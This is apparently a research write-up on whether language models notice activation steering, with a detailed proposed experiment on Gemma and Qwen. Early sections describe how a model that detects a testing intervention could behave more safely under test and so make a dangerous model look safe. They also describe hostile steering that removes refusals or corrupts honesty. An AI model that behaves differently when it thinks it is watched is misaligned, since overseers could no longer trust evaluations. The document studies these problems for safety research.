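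Noticing would usually push the error the other way. Ordinary users of Claude can't alter its activations, so a model that recognizes an intervention has strong evidence that researchers are studying it. Suppose it then behaves as it would in any test. If q is the share of trials on which it notices, the measured rate of misbehavior is

R = (1 − q)·r(deployed) + q·r(tested)

A model might misbehave in 10% of cases when it believes it is deployed and 1% when it believes it is being tested. If it never notices the steering, researchers would measure the true 10%. If it notices in 40% of trials, they would measure 6.4%, and at 90% they would measure 1.9%. Occasional noticing therefore distorts the measurement only a little, but frequent noticing could make a dangerous model look safe.

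In the system card, cooperation with misuse increased despite any noticing of the steering, so noticing can only have made the increase smaller. The near-zero rates of blackmail and sabotage are harder to interpret, because Claude may have no tendency toward either, may have stayed aware of the test without saying so, or may have detected the steering.

The control vectors show that steering with unrelated content doesn't cause the same rise in misbehavior, but a model could notice them more or less often than the testing vector. If it noticed the train vectors more often and became more careful, the comparison would make the testing vector look more harmful than it is.

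Other uses of steering raise similar problems. A researcher might add an honesty vector to see whether a model confesses to something, or an evil persona vector to check whether a monitoring system catches it. The transcript might not show whether the model noticed the persona vector and played the villain because it thought the researcher wanted that, or missed the vector and behaved as a model with those tendencies would.

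### Hostile steering

People who run open-weight models can steer them freely, and someone who gained control of a company's servers could do the same to its models. Whether a model would notice and tell its users depends on the same factors as in safety testing. A model is most likely to report an injected topic unrelated to the conversation, although even the better open models miss many of these. It would probably report changes to tone, loyalty or willingness to flatter less often, and the removal of refusal less often still.

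Attacks on honesty are a special case because they affect how reliable any of the model's answers about itself are. A model's statement that nobody has tampered with it is already weak evidence, and after such an attack it may be no evidence at all.

A model's report of steering would also not stop the attack. Steering still worked on models trained to detect it, and most users never ask a model about its internal state. An outside observer may be better placed to notice steering. For example, unsteered models recognized emotions in text written by steered models that had not reported them. Without relying on what the model notices, companies can restrict who can change its activations and compare its replies with those of an untouched copy.

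## An experiment to test the predictions

An experiment to separate the five explanations would need a model that clearly reports some vectors, which Ferrara's models did not. Nobody has run the design proposed here. Gemma-3-27B is the natural first choice because it detects many word vectors and researchers can inspect its gates. Repeating the experiment on Qwen3-235B could show whether the results are specific to Gemma.

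### Making the vectors comparable

The study would use 120 vectors in each of four classes: topical, dispositional, stylistic and random. Researchers don't usually build the first three classes the same way, but here they would have to, because the source of a vector can affect how well it steers. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering procedure fixed and changed only the text and token positions that supplied the vectors. Vectors read from the last token of an instruction, such as one to answer with many emojis, produced the intended behavior 47.6% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for vectors averaged over answers that showed the behavior.

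Researchers would compute each vector by taking the model's activation at the last token before it replies to an instruction, such as "talk about bread", "flatter the user" or "write formally", and subtracting the average activation for neutral instructions. Persona vectors come from averages over whole answers, so the results might not apply to them. For 30 of the traits, researchers would therefore make a second vector by the persona-vector method.

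If the two vectors in one of these pairs make the model equally flattering but it reports only one of them, flattery itself can't be the reason. Such pairs seem to exist. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites work in which vectors for a doubting or scrutinizing persona reduced sycophancy 68% to 98% as much as a purpose-made vector did, although they pointed in a largely unrelated direction. The same paper argues that typical sets of examples are so small that overfitting must be checked for, so researchers should confirm on new prompts that each vector does what its name suggests.

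The simplest choice for the random class is a direction drawn at random. Some researchers instead shuffle the positive and negative labels on the examples, then compute the vector as usual. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found in *SteerCheck* that about a quarter of the vectors they made this way had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the vector computed from the correct labels. A model that reported such a vector might be responding to what remained of the trait in it.

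Researchers would add each vector, subtract it, and project it out. Each vector's content would fit only half of the conversations. For example, they would add a praise vector both when a user shares a poem and when the model is drafting a contract, and a bread vector both in conversations about breakfast and in unrelated ones.

The choice of layer could also favor one class. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used 50 concepts to pick the layer and strength. Gemma gave clean reports on 38.0% of trials with those concepts and 33.0% with the rest. If researchers chose the layer using topics alone, topics would gain a similar advantage over traits. They should choose it separately for each class, using vectors they leave out of the main test.

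### Matching by length and by effect

Researchers would run the additions and subtractions twice. In the first run, the vectors would have equal length relative to the activation, which is the measure *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) recommends. In the second, they would affect the model's output equally.

Equal length does not ensure equal effect, however. Luo and colleagues measure the effect with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which, like the Jensen-Shannon divergence, grows as steering changes the next-word probabilities. For small pushes it is approximately

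KL ≈ ½ · c² · (vᵀFv)

where c is the length of the push, v is its direction, and F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to movement in each direction. Suppose vᵀFv is 4 for bread and 1 for warmth. At equal lengths, the bread vector has four times the effect, so the model might notice bread only because it received the larger dose.

Matching by effect removes this problem, but it requires the warmth vector to be twice as long as the bread vector. A model that is poor at noticing traits might notice this one because the vector is so long. If the gap disappears under effect matching, traits and topics could be equally noticeable, or the extra length could have hidden a real difference.

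Some traits can't be matched by effect. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steering Qwen3-8B toward hyperbole raised its hyperbole score by 42.28 points on average, while steering it toward respectfulness lowered its respectfulness score by 1.62, because the model was already respectful. If researchers drop traits like respectfulness, the remaining ones are mostly exaggerated or undesirable, and probably easier to notice. Researchers should keep these traits in the length-matched comparison and report how many they had to leave out of the effect-matched one.

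Luo and colleagues tuned each vector to a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens on neutral prompts. But a flattery vector may have little effect on those prompts and a large effect when a user asks for an opinion on a poem. The proposed study would therefore measure the divergence on conversations like those in the test, and have a judge rate how strongly each reply shows the intended content. Researchers would need to check the judge against human ratings, since the automatic judge in *SteerCheck* failed that check.

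Steering can also damage a model in ways that reveal the steering. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models toward and away from seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). He chose the strongest setting that kept score losses on three standard tests within a limit, then tested it unchanged on new questions. When the limit was one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings still had the intended effect and stayed within the limit, compared with 72.7% when it was three points. The proposed study could use the three-point limit and leave each setting unchanged once it is chosen.

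Before injecting anything, researchers would also measure the spread σ of ordinary activations along each vector, which gives the ratio a/σ for a push of length a, and score how well the vector reaches the reporting circuit. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a simple regression on the word vectors explained 44.4% of the variation in Gemma's detection rates, while vector length correlated only weakly with detection (−0.15). Researchers could fit the same kind of regression to topics and see whether it predicts which traits Gemma reports.

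### Trials without a vector

About 1,000 trials for each wording of the question would involve no intervention, roughly as many as Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran.

Every class would also have controls that use a prompt instead of an internal intervention. The control for the flattery vector would be an instruction to flatter the user, and the control for the formality vector would be an instruction to write formally. The closest equivalent to a random vector is a string of unrelated words. Researchers would adjust each instruction until the judge rated the replies about as flattering, or as formal, as the steered ones.

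The model would also answer unrelated yes-or-no questions while each vector is active. In Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' study, injecting concepts into Gemma never turned a correct "no" into a "yes" on 100 factual questions, but an agreeableness vector might. The set should include questions whose correct answer is "yes", questions on which the model is unsure, and questions it has been trained to answer "no", such as whether it can feel hands. Researchers would record the yes and no logits as well as the answers.

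### Three ways to ask

The model would get one of three questions in each trial:

- whether it detects an injected thought about something
- whether it detects a change in its tone or inclinations
- whether any unusual content or manner came from its ordinary processing, from instructions in the text, or from an experimenter who changed its activations, with "nothing unusual" as a fourth option

If the usual wording makes traits harder to detect, the second question should improve detection of traits more than detection of topics. But it might just make the model more likely to say yes, so the experiment should measure the false-alarm rate separately for each wording. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, prompts that described injections as "strong associations" lowered the hit rate and raised the false-alarm rate in both models tested. A prompt that required a rigid answer format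 suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen3-235B.

The labels on the answer options, and their order, can change the result. Zou and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to find the altered token. On trials where no token had been altered, it correctly answered "none" 97% of the time if the options had letters in alphabetical order, but only 13% of the time if they had digits in shuffled order. The proposed study would rotate labels and positions, and test the model with each set of labels before using that set.

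Researchers would also run trials for each vector using the two-passage choice mentioned in the predictions for safety steering, altering each passage in turn.

### The first answer and later answers

Researchers would score the first answer token separately, before the model has produced any steered text that could give it clues. However, Gemma may not begin its reply with an answer. One of its reports of an injected thought about chocolate started "Oh... oh wow. Okay. Yes." *Latent Introspection* avoids this problem by starting the reply with "The answer is" and measuring the probability of the next word.

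In a second set of trials, the steered model would respond to an ordinary request and then answer the question about itself. An unsteered copy would read the same conversation and answer the same question. Only the steered model's advantage over the copy would count as evidence that it used its internal state. Researchers would run some of these trials with the vector still active during the question and others with it switched off.

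First-token scoring would miss a trait that the model reports only after some reasoning, and a model may need to write several words before it can describe a subtle change in tone. The second measure would catch such a trait, but researchers would then need the unsteered copy to tell whether the reasoning drew on anything besides the text.

### Looking for a signal that goes unreported

A "no" can mean that nothing in the model registered the change, or that something did but training led the model to deny it. To help distinguish these cases, researchers would record the activity of Gemma's gates in each trial and use the logit lens to read the probability of "yes" at each layer. They would take both measurements during the unrelated questions too.

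In *Don't Ask*, asking a model to rate its state changed that state, and the ratings mostly tracked the activations after the question, not those before it. The proposed study would therefore measure activations both before and after the question.

A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, is harder to interpret. Researchers add the vector to the activations, so detecting it there reveals little about the model. Ferrara could identify the injected state from Llama-3.1-8B's last layer with 99.5% accuracy, yet the model's output did not favor the right answer. Adding the pain direction at the token where the model gave its report also did not make it answer "pain".

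A more informative probe would be trained to separate steered from unsteered trials with one set of vectors and tested on new ones. Success would suggest that different vectors produce a common signal, though the model might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers could copy the signal into an unsteered trial and see whether the model reports an injection. When logits are read from a middle layer, a low probability of "yes" may mean only that the signal is not yet in a form that the model's final step can decode.

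### How many vectors the study needs

Suppose that the model reports 45% of topical vectors and 10% of dispositional ones, with false alarms on 1% of untouched trials. Then

topics: d′ = z(0.45) − z(0.01) = −0.13 + 2.33 ≈ 2.2

traits: d′ = z(0.10) − z(0.01) = −1.28 + 2.33 ≈ 1.0

The model would be much worse at noticing traits but could still notice them, so the strong version of the common guess would be wrong. These values depend on an accurate estimate of the false-alarm rate, but 160 untouched trials would produce only between one and two false alarms on average. If there happened to be none, counted as a half, the value for topics would be 2.6. If there were three, it would be about 2.0.

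A gap this wide is easy to find. A gap between 45% and 30% is a more demanding target. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent trials in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [0.45 · 0.55 + 0.30 · 0.70] / 0.15² ≈ 160

Trials that share a vector are not independent, since Gemma reports some words every time and others never. If r is the share of the variation between trials that comes from differences between vectors, and each vector gets m trials, the number of vectors needed per class is

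vectors = n · [1 + (m − 1) · r] / m

Two sets of results give rough estimates of r. If detection rates vary between vectors with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points around Gemma's average of 38.2%, r is about 0.4. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues sampled five replies for each of 150 concepts and found clean reports in 32.1% of the replies (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 39.2%). That interval is about twice as wide as it would be if the 750 replies were independent, which implies an r of about 0.7.

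| Trials per vector | Vectors per class if r = 0.4 | Vectors per class if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 |
| 5 | 84 | 122 |
| 10 | 74 | 117 |
| 100 | 65 | 113 |

Increasing the trials per vector from 10 to 100 barely reduces the number of vectors needed. With 120 vectors per class and 10 trials each, the study would have enough power even at the higher value of r. The main test would then combine 480 vectors, five interventions (addition and subtraction, each matched in two ways, plus projection) and three questions, with 10 trials of each combination, for a total of 72,000 steered answers before the controls. Ferrara collected 88,200 reports in his main experiments, so this is a realistic size.

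Some vectors could be near-duplicates, which would reduce the number of independent vectors. "Warm", "friendly" and "kind" may give almost the same direction, and 120 distinct styles could be hard to find. Researchers would have to group vectors with high cosine similarity and treat each group as one unit. Comparing two wordings of the question should require fewer vectors, because each vector is tested with both wordings, so differences in how detectable the vectors are largely cancel out.

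### What the results would mean

Two of the explanations will be hard to separate because a/σ and the effect on output may rise together, and either could then explain detection. To separate them, researchers would need vectors that are high on one measure and low on the other, such as a push well within the normal range that still changes the reply a great deal. They would also need to decide in advance how to interpret each result, because with this many conditions some comparison will fit almost any explanation. More than one of these results could occur at once.

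| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Traits lag behind topics, but not after the analysis accounts for a/σ | Traits are harder to notice because they vary more in ordinary use |
| Traits catch up when the question mentions tone or inclination, with no rise in false alarms | The usual question hides traits by asking about a thought |
| Vectors with equal effect and equal a/σ differ in detection, and the regression score predicts which ones the model reports | Some vectors reach the reporting circuit and others don't |
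| The gap appears in yes-or-no answers, including unrelated ones, but not in the choice between passages | Trait vectors change how the model answers |
| A gap at equal length disappears at equal effect, even where a/σ still differs | Traits and topics are equally noticeable when they change the output equally |
| Traits lag in every condition and no measurement accounts for it | The common guess, for a reason outside the five explanations |
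| Topics and traits score alike in every condition, well above chance | The common guess is wrong for this model |
| The model gives the same source for a vector and for the matching instruction | It notices an unusual state but can't tell where it came from |
| Reports appear only after the model has written a reply, and an unsteered copy does equally well | The model is reading its own text |
| The gates respond to traits only when the question is about an injection, but the model answers "no" | The model registers traits and fails to report them |
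| The model misses vectors of every class | Nothing about traits in particular |
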